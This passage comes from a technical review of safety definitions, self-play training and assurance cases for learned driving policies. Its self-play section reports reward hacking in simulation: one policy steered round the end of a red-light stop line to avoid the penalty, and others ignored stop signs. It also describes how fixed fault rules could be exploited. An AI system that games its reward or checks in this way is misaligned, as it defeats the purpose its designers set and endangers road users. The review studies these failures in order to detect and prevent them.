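Elli instead used a computer program to search for parameter values that bring the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps people left in ordinary driving, while still separating those gaps from the ones recorded in hard-braking events. For validation, she then replaced a response time of 1.92 seconds with an assumed 0.5 seconds for an automated car. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) presents using both ordinary driving and hard-braking events as a cross-check that needs little data from dangerous situations.

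Fitting the parameters to what people do is partly circular, because most people will then comply whether or not the gaps are long enough. *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* (2021) has a similar weakness. Its controller avoided collisions behind human drivers in simulation but followed too closely at high speed, so the researchers added a minimum time headway of 0.4 seconds, or 8 metres at 20 m/s. They chose that value because it was the shortest headway in their driving data.

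A count of violations is also a poor measure of danger unless it includes their size. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a general safe-distance rule, rather than RSS, to 14.3 million data points from Waymo's public recordings. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others violated it only slightly. The average compliance score was 0.867 out of 1, with hardly any scores below 0.4.

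### What the sensors miss

Some of the apparent violations in those recordings came from sensor errors that showed vehicles overlapping each other. The original RSS formula does not allow for such errors. Roohi and colleagues note that it assumes every car always knows the exact speed of every other car.

Small errors matter most when the required gap is short. Suppose an automated car in state A overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s. It therefore overestimates the front car's stopping distance by 2.6 metres and calculates a safe gap of 3.4 metres instead of 6. Engineers can add a margin for an error of known size, but Koopman and colleagues object that sensor noise has no strict upper limit. A run of bad measurements is always possible, and a car that has to brake within a fraction of a second can't wait for enough measurements to rule that out.

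A safety margin doesn't help with an object that the sensors miss entirely, because the car never calculates a distance to it. The same is true of anything hidden from view, unless the car assumes that something might be there. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but less than 5 from 20 km/h. If it has to be able to stop for a child stepping out from behind any parked car, it must drive very slowly along every residential street. Koopman and colleagues expect permanent gridlock if cars treat every parked vehicle as hiding a child. They prefer that the car estimate the risk from context, for example by slowing sharply when a ball rolls into the road. This is sensible, but the car can then no longer guarantee that it will stop for a hidden child, because it is guessing where children are likely to be.

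### Brakes, roads and delays

A car's own braking ability is also uncertain. Brakes fade when they overheat, tyres wear, and grip used for turning is not available for stopping. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. If the coefficient of friction on ice is 0.1, a 10 per cent slope cancels the braking force, and the car cannot stop however large its following distance is.

Koopman and colleagues calculated how the required gap depends on the rear car's braking. For this calculation, they assumed that both cars travel at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

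| Rear car can brake at least at | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 1 g | 16.7 m |
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

A car that sets its following distance for braking at 0.6 g, but can brake at only 0.3 g, leaves less than half the distance it needs. The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road. After snow, the front car's tyres may run on cleared tracks while the rear car's, slightly to one side, are on ice. Althoff and Lösch assume equal braking, which is reasonable for the dry roads in their recordings but not when the cars' grip differs.

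Delay is easier to measure, but the values of 0.3 and 0.5 seconds above are both assumptions. Althoff and Lösch based theirs on experience with their own vehicles. Using 0.2 or 0.4 seconds instead made little difference to their results, and at most 4.1 per cent of following gaps were too short. They also assumed that the car tracks every vehicle around it and that perception adds no significant delay.

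### When a network approximates the safe set

Even if all these numbers were right, the safe set might be wrong. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, a filter that relied only on a network $\hat V$, trained to approximate the value function $V$, still allowed some collisions. When $\hat V$ is too high, the filter may accept a state from which a crash is unavoidable, whereas an estimate that is too low only makes the car too cautious.

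The network therefore does not have to match $V$ exactly. It is enough that the states it accepts, those with $\hat V(x) \ge 0$, form a safe set, even if not the largest one:

$$l(x) \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_u \min_d \hat V(f(x,u,d)) \ge 0$$

Here $d$ is again the disturbance. A program can verify these conditions by dividing the states into small boxes and calculating bounds on the network's output over each box. As with the grid for $V$ itself, the number of boxes multiplies with each added variable. Six variables with 100 divisions each need $10^{12}$ boxes, although larger boxes can cover regions where the conditions clearly hold or clearly fail.

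Testing random states takes less computation. If 3,000 of them show no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.1 per cent of states fail. But failures are likely to lie near the boundary of the safe set, and a car in dense traffic may spend much of its time there. Both methods check the network only against a model of traffic, so neither would reveal whether a real front car can brake harder than the model allows.

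### The price of wide margins

Engineers could choose values so pessimistic that real conditions are almost never worse. The car would then stay hundreds of metres behind the car ahead on a dry summer road in case of ice, wait at junctions until they were empty, and rarely find a gap to merge into. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use such a car or that other drivers would tolerate it. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) reports that one extension of RSS, designed to handle additional dangerous situations, could also make cars too cautious.

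Wide gaps might even create danger, because another driver may cut in and force the car to drop back, which opens a gap for the next driver. Althoff and Lösch tested whether this would be a problem and found that automated cars would fit into traffic well, because their safe distances are so short. However, this result depends on the automated car braking fully. If it plans to brake comfortably at 4 m/s², as in the RSS examples, the required gap in state A grows from 6 to about 34 metres, and cut-ins become a concern again.

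Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as a flat, dry motorway within a narrow range of speeds, and proving safety separately in each. The car can then follow closely on a good road and leave more room in snow. The proofs remain exact, but whether they apply depends on the car correctly identifying its current conditions.

### Learning what the driver ahead might do

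Another response is to learn the bounds from each driver during the encounter. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small set of accelerations that a neighbouring driver might use, and enlarges it whenever the driver accelerates, brakes or steers outside it. The program uses this set to calculate the reachable set of the neighbour's vehicle for the next 4 seconds. The result is much like the regions in set-based prediction, but it is based on the driver's observed behaviour.

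The car plans two paths that share their first 0.4 seconds. One is efficient and assumes that the other vehicle keeps its current velocity. The second is a backup that stays outside the reachable set. The car can therefore drive at a normal speed as long as a safe backup path remains.

The main test used a cut-in from recorded American highway traffic. A driver in the leftmost lane moved one lane to the right, paused, and then abruptly moved right again as the automated car approached at 20 m/s. The researchers ran this scenario three times at each of 11 initial time headways from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds, with simulated sensor noise.

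| Planner | Collisions | Minimum distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sets, with a backup path | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.31 m/s |
| Fixed "worst-case" sets, with a backup path | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.75 m/s |
| Learned sets, without a backup path | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.28 m/s |
| Same planner, constant-velocity prediction only | 27.27% | 0.31 m | 19.86 m/s |
| Earlier planner with constant-velocity prediction | 18.18% | 0.35 m | 20.21 m/s |

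The minimum distances seem to be averages, since even planners that collided have positive values. The new method was 23 per cent faster than the one with fixed sets and only 3 per cent slower than the same planner with no allowance for uncertainty. The backup path matters as much as the learning, because learned sets without one produced the slowest driving. The speed advantage also depends on good sensors. When the researchers multiplied the noise variance by five, the method still avoided every collision, but its mean speed fell to 16.4 m/s and it lost most of its advantage over the fixed sets.

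The 33 runs produced no collisions, but they were all variations on one cut-in, and even 33 independent runs without a collision would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 9 per cent. The researchers also tested a simulated junction and one-tenth-scale vehicles, again without collisions, but the small vehicles got their positions from a motion-capture system, so those tests provide little evidence about perception on a road.

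The proof also holds only while a driver stays within the learned set, so it doesn't cover a driver who does something new. In this test, the set initially allowed sideways acceleration of just 0.1 m/s², which would let a driver drift at most 20 centimetres in two seconds, before any allowance for noise and the size of the vehicles. If a steady driver suddenly swerves, the program enlarges the set only after the swerve has begun. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the learned sets. Even the "worst-case" planner allowed only 3 m/s² of acceleration or braking, far less than in an emergency stop.

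### Bounds that hold most of the time

Conformal prediction accepts that some predictions will be wrong and controls how many. Engineers collect $n$ past predictions of, say, where a vehicle will be in two seconds, and measure the errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$. If they can tolerate a failure rate α, they draw a circle around each new prediction with radius

$$q = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest error}$$

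With 999 past predictions and α = 0.01, $q$ is the 990th smallest error. The vehicle will then be inside the circle with a probability of at least 99 per cent. This holds however poor the prediction model is, though a poorer model produces a larger circle.

The main condition is that the new case could equally well have been one of the old ones. This condition fails if the car enters a different city, or if a new driving policy changes how other road users react to the car. The 99 per cent is also an average over all cases, so, as with a limit on average cost, failures can be much more frequent in one kind of situation, such as cut-ins.

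Sampling can also produce a safe set with a probabilistic guarantee. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2021) estimates "almost safe" sets for a stated domain, such as following another vehicle within 50 metres at 20 to 35 m/s. On recordings of German motorways, the method rated truck drivers as more dangerous than car drivers, even though car drivers had shorter times-to-collision on average. This mostly agreed with fatality rates per mile, which is encouraging, but comparing two groups cannot show that the probabilities are right.

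### Measuring the assumptions

The dispute would be easier to settle if developers published how often each assumption fails within a stated operational design domain. A proof that rules out collisions under its assumptions would then give a bound for real roads:

$$P(\text{collision}) \le \sum_i P(\text{assumption } i \text{ fails})$$

The bound holds even if several assumptions fail at once, as they might on an icy night. But it can show that a car causes fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles only if the failures of all the assumptions add up to less than that rate. Unsafe cut-ins alone are far more common. Developers would therefore also have to estimate how often each kind of failure leads to a collision, which takes simulation or a great deal of driving.

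The Institute of Automated Mobility's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project in Arizona has begun part of this work. It aims to set and validate parameters for safety measures using existing American driving data. Researchers can use such recordings to measure how hard people brake and how closely they cut in. Only with the developers' own logs can they measure how often a car's sensors miss a vehicle that should have been visible, how long the car takes to respond, and how well it brakes in the rain.

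Investigators could test a safety proof directly by checking crash logs for failed assumptions. If the proof and its implementation are correct, every collision they were supposed to prevent must involve at least one failed assumption. A single such collision without one would show that the proof or the software based on it is wrong.

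## Do trained policies exploit the definition they are given?

Training in a simulator also depends on assumptions about traffic that are implicit in how the simulated drivers behave, and engineers may never write them down. A policy that trains for the equivalent of thousands of years can adapt closely to those drivers and to every detail of its reward. Supporters of training at scale expect enough varied experience to produce robust driving, even from a simple reward, while sceptics expect the policy to satisfy the written reward in simulated traffic without driving safely in the sense the engineers meant.

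### Practising against copies

In self-play, the policy being trained controls every vehicle in the simulator. Each vehicle has its own destination and view of the road, and the algorithm learns from all of them at once. At first they drive almost at random. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the situations become harder without anyone designing them.

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss and a strong enough strategy works against any opponent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that driving is probably different, because road users can gain or lose together. They therefore need shared conventions, and self-play may produce the wrong ones. If one group of simulated cars learned to keep left and another to keep right, each would drive safely on its own, but the two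 groups would crash when they met.

### What Gigaflow achieved

The best evidence for the supporters comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025). Its policy trained without any human driving data in Gigaflow, a simulator that ran 38,400 small worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

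The reward added points for reaching goals and keeping to the lane, and subtracted points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The researchers randomised the weight of each part for every simulated driver, a technique called reward conditioning. Each driver observed its own weights but not other drivers' weights. Most drove normally, some were likely to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic, so the policy had to handle neighbours whose intentions were hidden from it.

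The researchers then tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. It beat the previous best result on all three, although each used different traffic and scored driving differently. For example, CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights and rewards progress. In CARLA, the policy scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes. The CARLA result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads than the other two, because the training maps were altered versions of CARLA's maps.

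On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or 0.42 per cent. Replaying the human driver's trajectory produced collisions in 0.61 per cent of scenes, so the simulator itself must cause some collisions. The researchers examined all 187 and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

In long simulated drives among copies of itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. In the 44,097 Waymax scenes, it caused five collisions. Each scene was under 100 metres long, so together they cover at most about 4,400 km, which gives a rate of at least one at-fault collision every 880 km. The recorded scenes may be harder than average driving, and faulty simulated traffic contributed to some of the five collisions, but the gap is too large to treat the 3 million km figure as an estimate for unfamiliar traffic.

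### The way round a red light

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen built a similar system (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026), which they hope to use on real roads in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a map of the city and also randomised the reward weights. Their simulator represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost up to 1 point for crossing the line while it was red.

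The policy sometimes steered into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the stop line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. This is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The other parts of the reward were too weak to discourage this manoeuvre. If the simulator measured the car's direction relative to the oncoming lane, the policy would lose about 0.5 points for two seconds in that lane at the highest weight, half the penalty for crossing the stop line.

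Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed 16 per cent to this trick. In the other 84 per cent, the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it was fully inside the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not. They believe Gigaflow's policy had a very similar reward, and do not know why it ran so few red lights.

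Their policy also ignored stop signs. The map of Tartu did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers set no penalty for driving past either kind of sign. In 62 per cent of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24 per cent it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14 per cent it drove on and created a dangerous situation. A cost that counts only collisions is zero in nearly all these cases, so it gives the policy no reason to stop at an empty junction.

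The researchers also constructed 63 scenarios in which two copies of the policy approached the same junction, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of scenarios the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the stop line changed which car gave way in only one scenario. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority, which could be dangerous among human drivers who expect cars on the side road to wait.

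The policy did learn to follow some traffic rules without a specific reward for them. When it started in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenarios. In 85 per cent of cases it gave way to pedestrians who were already crossing, usually by passing behind them, but it stopped for pedestrians waiting at the kerb in only 39 per cent. In CARLA it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did.

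These results do not refute the case for scale, because the networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and the better one trained on only 57 years of driving. But scale alone would not remove the gap beside the red line. As long as going round the line loses less reward than waiting, a policy that is better at maximising this reward is more likely to go round it.

### Safe with copies, less safe with others

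The clearest evidence about unfamiliar traffic comes from Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained a policy by self-play with a simple reward for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They then tested it in 1,000 recorded scenes chosen for heavy interaction and varied what controlled the other vehicles. The table shows the share of scenes in which the tested car caused a collision. For comparison, it includes a rule-based planner and a hybrid that uses the self-play policy only when the rule-based planner finds no acceptable manoeuvre.

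| Other vehicles | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Separate policy, aggressive setting | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based driver model | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Model trained by imitation | 4.6% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Separate policy, cautious setting | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 3.1% | 14.6% |

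The rule-based driver model is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions in IDM traffic as it did among copies of itself. Cautious traffic was also more dangerous for the policy than aggressive traffic, perhaps because its copies rarely hesitated.

The 21.2 per cent figure for replayed drivers should be read most carefully, because recorded vehicles cannot react. That does not explain the whole figure, since the rule-based planner faced the same recordings and caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of scenes. But the planner did so partly by driving more cautiously, and it reached its goal in 21 per cent of the replayed scenes, compared with 64 per cent for the self-play policy.

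Longer training did not steadily reduce the policy's collisions with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Over 100 billion steps of experience, the policy's collision rate with copies of itself stayed close to zero, while its rate with IDM traffic remained about ten times higher. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap between the two rates.

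Distelzweig and colleagues trained this policy without randomised reward weights, so the result is evidence against plain self-play but not against Gigaflow. The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. Their policy caused collisions in 9.5 per cent of randomly chosen scenes with replayed drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.1 per cent for a plain self-play policy in a similar test. The two groups used the same family of simulator but trained their policies differently and used different rules for assigning fault.

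### The braking car ahead

In other situations self-play prevents crashes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies that drive from camera images, one trained to imitate recorded human driving and the other trained by a "teacher" that had itself been trained by self-play. The second policy controlled all the cars in a simplified simulator while the teacher, which was given every vehicle's exact position, demonstrated what each should do next. The researchers then adapted the second policy's vision to real camera images.

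In one illustrated case, a car ahead slows to a stop. The policy trained by self-play slows down, waits for the car to stop and steers around it, while the policy trained by imitation keeps going straight and hits it. One example cannot show how often this happens, but self-play also did better on average. In HUGSIM, which reconstructs real scenes as photorealistic simulations, the self-play version of a simple planner scored 33.2 points and the imitation version scored 20.7.

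Most of that advantage may come from practice rather than from the other cars being copies of the planner. When Rowe and colleagues trained the same planner by imitation in their own simulator, it scored 18.6. Letting it drive one car and learn from the teacher's corrections raised the score to 30.1, and letting it control all the cars added only 3.1 points.

In the hardest HUGSIM scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, a more complex version of the planner scored worse after self-play training (21.6) than after imitation (32.5). The imitation-trained policy tended to drive fast and sometimes outran the attackers, whereas the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. Driving fast therefore improved the imitation-trained policy's score, even though it made its crashes worse. Across all the scenes, that policy hit things at an average of 5.27 m/s, compared with 1.95 m/s for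 the self-play policy.

### Which states are rare

Both findings occur because a policy learns little about states that are rare in training. Human drivers usually slow down early, so recordings contain few cases of a car closing fast on a stopped vehicle. Imitation therefore provides little training for the last moment when braking still helps. In self-play, badly trained copies of the policy get into such situations constantly, and the policy learns how to get out of them.

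As the copies improve, other states become rare. Suppose a car gains 0.02 points by pushing into a gap and loses 1 point if the other driver does not give way and they crash. If its copies give way 99.9 per cent of the time, pushing in gains about 0.019 points on average. Among drivers who give way only 95 per cent of the time, it loses about 0.03 points on average. The policy has learned the best response to the traffic it trained in, which included too few stubborn drivers for it to learn another.

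This failure differs from the one at the red light, where the written rule had a gap. Engineers can close that gap by penalising any car that drives through a junction on red, as Sisask and colleagues suggest. In the merging example the rule is sound, because the penalty for a crash is the same in both kinds of traffic. Raising that penalty would make the policy more careful, but it would not correct the policy's estimate of how often other drivers give way.

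### Who assigns the fault

At-fault collision rates also depend on who assigns fault. In Gigaflow's Waymax test, the developers judged their own policy to be at fault in five of 187 collisions. They attributed most of the others to simulated cars that drove badly, such as by swerving into the policy's car, or to scenes that began with vehicles already overlapping. This is plausible, since the replayed human trajectories collided too. But counting only at-fault collisions reduces the rate from 0.42 to 0.011 per cent, and an independent reviewer might have assigned fault differently.

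Distelzweig and colleagues use fixed rules to assign fault for collisions. A car is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, but not if it is hit from behind, unless it was changing lanes. It is also at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. In Gigaflow's nuPlan test, four of the 15 collisions involved simulated pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. Gigaflow's developers blamed the pedestrians, but the car would be at fault under the fixed rules.

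Fixed rules for assigning fault are easier to check, but a policy could exploit them if they determined its penalties in training. Under these rules, a car that is standing still when another vehicle hits it is not at fault, so a policy could stop abruptly in front of a following car without being penalized. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has the same problem.

### What the remedies fix

Reward conditioning makes the simulated traffic more varied. In the Tartu simulator, a driver with a low collision weight of 0.05 lost only 0.1 points for a crash at 10 m/s, less than the 0.25 points it gained for reaching a waypoint. Only a tenth of drivers had a collision weight below 0.1, but they were involved in about half of all collisions. The policy therefore encountered many reckless drivers in training.

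Gigaflow's results suggest that randomising the reward weights works at a very large scale. The Tartu policy had the same kind of variety but still collided in 2.2 per cent of Waymax scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate. Randomised weights also cannot produce behaviour that no term of the reward describes, such as stopping at stop signs when no term gives drivers a reason to. Other differences between real road users may be missing too. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and the same motion model for every road user. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate motion models and rewards.

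Anchoring keeps the policy close to human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a small network τ to imitate recorded drivers, then trained the policy π by self-play to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\bigr]$$

The first term is the usual training objective, and the weight λ sets how strongly the policy is anchored to the imitator. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitator's. If the imitator would brake 90 per cent of the time in some state, the divergence is 1.76 for a policy that would brake 10 per cent of the time and 0.04 for one that would brake 80 per cent of the time.

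The researchers tested how much human driving the anchor needs, using replayed human drivers as traffic.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Fully successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the car left the road more often, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. The remaining collisions were milder, and the share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The anchored policy took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a drive, compared with 3.8 without the anchor, because it no longer rushed to its goal. Anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the 200 hardest scenes.

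An anchor can supply conventions that are hard to write as a reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way at a stop line, but recordings contain many examples. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a larger model of human driving and also rewards each action according to its probability under that model. This improved a standard realism score from 0.710 to 0.741. *TerraZero* notes a disadvantage, which is that anchoring ties the policy to recorded behaviour. That behaviour includes bad habits such as following too closely.

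Developers can test a policy with held-out traffic models, which they keep out of training. These tests can reveal that the policy has adapted too closely to its simulator, but they do not improve the policy. The tests stop being reliable if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes. Using several held-out models helps, because a policy that has adapted to one may still fail with another.

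### A test that both sides could accept

If robust driving emerges from experience, as supporters think, the collision rate in held-out traffic should keep falling as training grows. If the policy is mainly adapting to its simulator, as sceptics think, that rate should level off while the collision rate among copies of the policy approaches zero. Distelzweig and colleagues found the second pattern for plain self-play. Researchers could use existing methods to repeat the experiment with randomised reward weights, with and without an anchor, at Gigaflow's scale of a trillion steps. They would have to fix the traffic models and the rules for fault in advance, publish every collision, and have someone outside the team classify the collisions.

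Counting only collisions would miss the problems at red lights and stop signs. The same test should also measure how often the policy obeys each rule when it applies, including at empty junctions, and should define violations differently from the reward. Otherwise, a car that avoids the penalty in training by driving round the end of a red line would also pass the test.

Even a good result would not show that the policy is as safe as a human driver. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites human crash rates from one per 800,000 km, counting only crashes reported to the police, to one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At the San Francisco rate, human drivers would average about 0.2 crashes over the distance in Gigaflow's Waymax test. Researchers would need about 2.5 million such scenes to expect even ten human crashes. The simulated neighbours would also have to be realistic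 enough that collisions reflect the policy's driving and not the simulator's errors.

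## What each definition supports in an assurance case

Proofs, simulated drives and crash records each cover part of what a learned policy does on the road. Before the car carries passengers, its developers have to combine this evidence into one argument and show where each piece applies. They do this in an assurance case, which links claims to evidence. The case also includes arguments for why narrower claims together establish a broader one, and context, which is the set of conditions under which everything holds. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a separate symbol for each of these parts.

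Suppose a safety filter that uses the braking-distance barrier supervises a learned policy on dry, level motorways at up to 20 m/s. The top claim is that the car will not run into the vehicle ahead. The argument for this claim is that the filter keeps the car in the safe set. That argument depends on at least the following narrower claims.

| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An action that passes the filter keeps the car in the safe set, if the assumptions hold | Mathematical proof |
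| The software calculates the formula correctly, and no action bypasses it | Code verification, tests with deliberate faults |
| The car brakes at 8 m/s² or harder within 0.3 seconds | Brake tests, including with worn tyres and hot brakes |
| The measured gap and speeds are within a stated error | Comparison with more accurate instruments |
| The vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Recordings of traffic on these roads |

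The proof supports only the first row. The claim in the last row is almost certainly false as written, because the vehicle ahead could crash and stop almost instantly. The developers would have to replace "never" with a rate, which would make the top claim a claim about a rate too. A reviewer could accept all five rows and still reject the conclusion, because none of them covers the case where another car cuts in and leaves the car running the learned policy outside its safe set.

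### Six stages for a learned vehicle

Imrie and colleagues developed AMLAS-RL, a method for building such a case for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for networks that learn from labelled examples. Their running example is the simulated delivery vehicle with the three requirements on arrivals, unsafe zones and collisions. The vehicle takes 48 range readings as input and sets the speeds of its two wheels. It has to cross an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle before it uses up its 250 units of energy, at one unit per time step.

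In the first stage, engineers look for hazards and turn them into safety requirements. For the delivery vehicle, they found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones during a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions mattered because a damaged vehicle endangers the people who retrieve it. The team also set a minimum success rate of 60 per cent, based on its knowledge of the task. AMLAS assumes these requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the rest of the safety case, so if a 10 per cent collision rate is far too high, the later stages will not reveal it.

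The second stage translates the requirements into a form that suits the learned component. For an object detector, that might be a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. The delivery policy controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements stay the same, but the team marks the limits on unsafe zones and collisions as conflicting with the aim of reaching the goal. This warns the developers that training may produce a policy that breaks those limits to reach the goal.

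The third stage differs most from the original method. A reinforcement learner has no fixed dataset to inspect, because its simulator produces new data in response to its actions. Imrie and colleagues therefore apply the usual data requirements to the simulator. It has to reproduce the vehicle's real motion and sensor inputs, cover the whole operating environment, and repeat important situations often enough for the policy to learn from them.

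This stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the system, so they can't tune the policy to pass it. Testing a driving policy in held-out traffic serves the same purpose.

In the fourth stage, the developers choose a reward and train the policy. The reward at step $t$ is

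$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and β is a weight. The penalty $c_t$ is 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This reward does not encode the requirements. The twenty-first step in an unsafe zone breaks the limit but receives the same penalty as the first, and a hundred such steps receive the same total penalty as one collision. No term represents the energy supply. A policy could therefore improve its reward while moving further from satisfying the claims in the safety case, so verification needs its own measures.

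The verification team worked independently in the fifth stage. It ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour that tracks the remaining energy, the distances to the obstacle and the zones, and the mission's progress. PRISM, a model-checking program, then calculated the probability of each outcome in that model.

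| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 in any mission | at most 10% |
| Developers' own test | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Random positions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Because the vehicle failed two requirements near the obstacle, Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to reconsider all three plans. In the sixth stage, deployment, which they describe only hypothetically, the team would test the policy inside the complete delivery system and log the events that led up to each fault. The log might expose reward hacking, such as a policy that always drives in reverse and so endangers the goods. It might also lead the team to add a shield, also called a safety filter, that replaces dangerous actions.

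### What the vehicle's results establish

Because the team tested only the average time in unsafe zones, it could have missed many violations of the 20-step limit. The vehicle spent about 7,755 steps in unsafe zones across the 500 random trials. That total would allow up to 369 missions with 21 steps each, so nearly three-quarters of the missions could have broken the limit without changing the average. The team could instead require that at most 1 per cent of missions exceed 20 steps. About 300 random missions without a violation would then support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

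The measured success rate of 60.8 per cent doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60 per cent requirement, because with 500 trials it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 65 per cent. If the measured rate stayed the same, it would take about 10,000 trials to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. The 57.6 per cent measured near the obstacle has a wider range, from about 51 to 64 per cent, which also includes 60 per cent. The tests therefore don't show that the vehicle meets this requirement in the first case or fails it in the second.

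The random trials support the claim that the collision rate is within the limit of 10 per cent, since the true rate is unlikely to be above about 7 per cent. Near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 trials would still be consistent with a true rate slightly above the limit.

The results depend on where the vehicle starts, so the assurance case could specify how often each kind of start occurs or require the policy to pass for each kind separately. Requiring separate passes is safer if nobody knows where the vehicle will be used, but this takes many more trials.

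Model checking gives exact answers about the simplified model, but the transition probabilities come from simulated drives by the same policy, so it cannot reveal an error in the simulator. It also depends on translating each requirement correctly. The printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they literally require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions, although the accompanying text and results make the intended meaning clear. The 7.56 per cent collision rate in the developers' own test is also inconsistent with the planned 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions. Neither error changes the conclusion here, but an assessor has to trace the evidence back to its source to know that.

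### The five definitions compared

Each definition of safety supports a different claim about a driving policy and brings its own assumptions into the case.

| Definition | Claim it supports | Assumption it adds | Evidence it needs | Commonest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | The car can always avoid a collision | Other road users, brakes and sensors stay within stated bounds | A proof, and measurements of every bound | Events outside the bounds, such as unsafe cut-ins |
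| RSS | The car does not cause collisions | The chosen distances and responses amount to reasonable care | A proof, and logs showing how each dangerous situation arose | Crashes that other people cause |
| Near misses and learned risk | The car keeps further from crashes than a comparison group | Near misses predict crashes for this policy | Recordings matched with later crashes | No check of that relationship for automated cars |
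| Cost limit | Average cost stays below the limit | Simulated traffic resembles real traffic | Tests in held-out traffic, with measures other than the reward | Dangerous situations hidden in the average |
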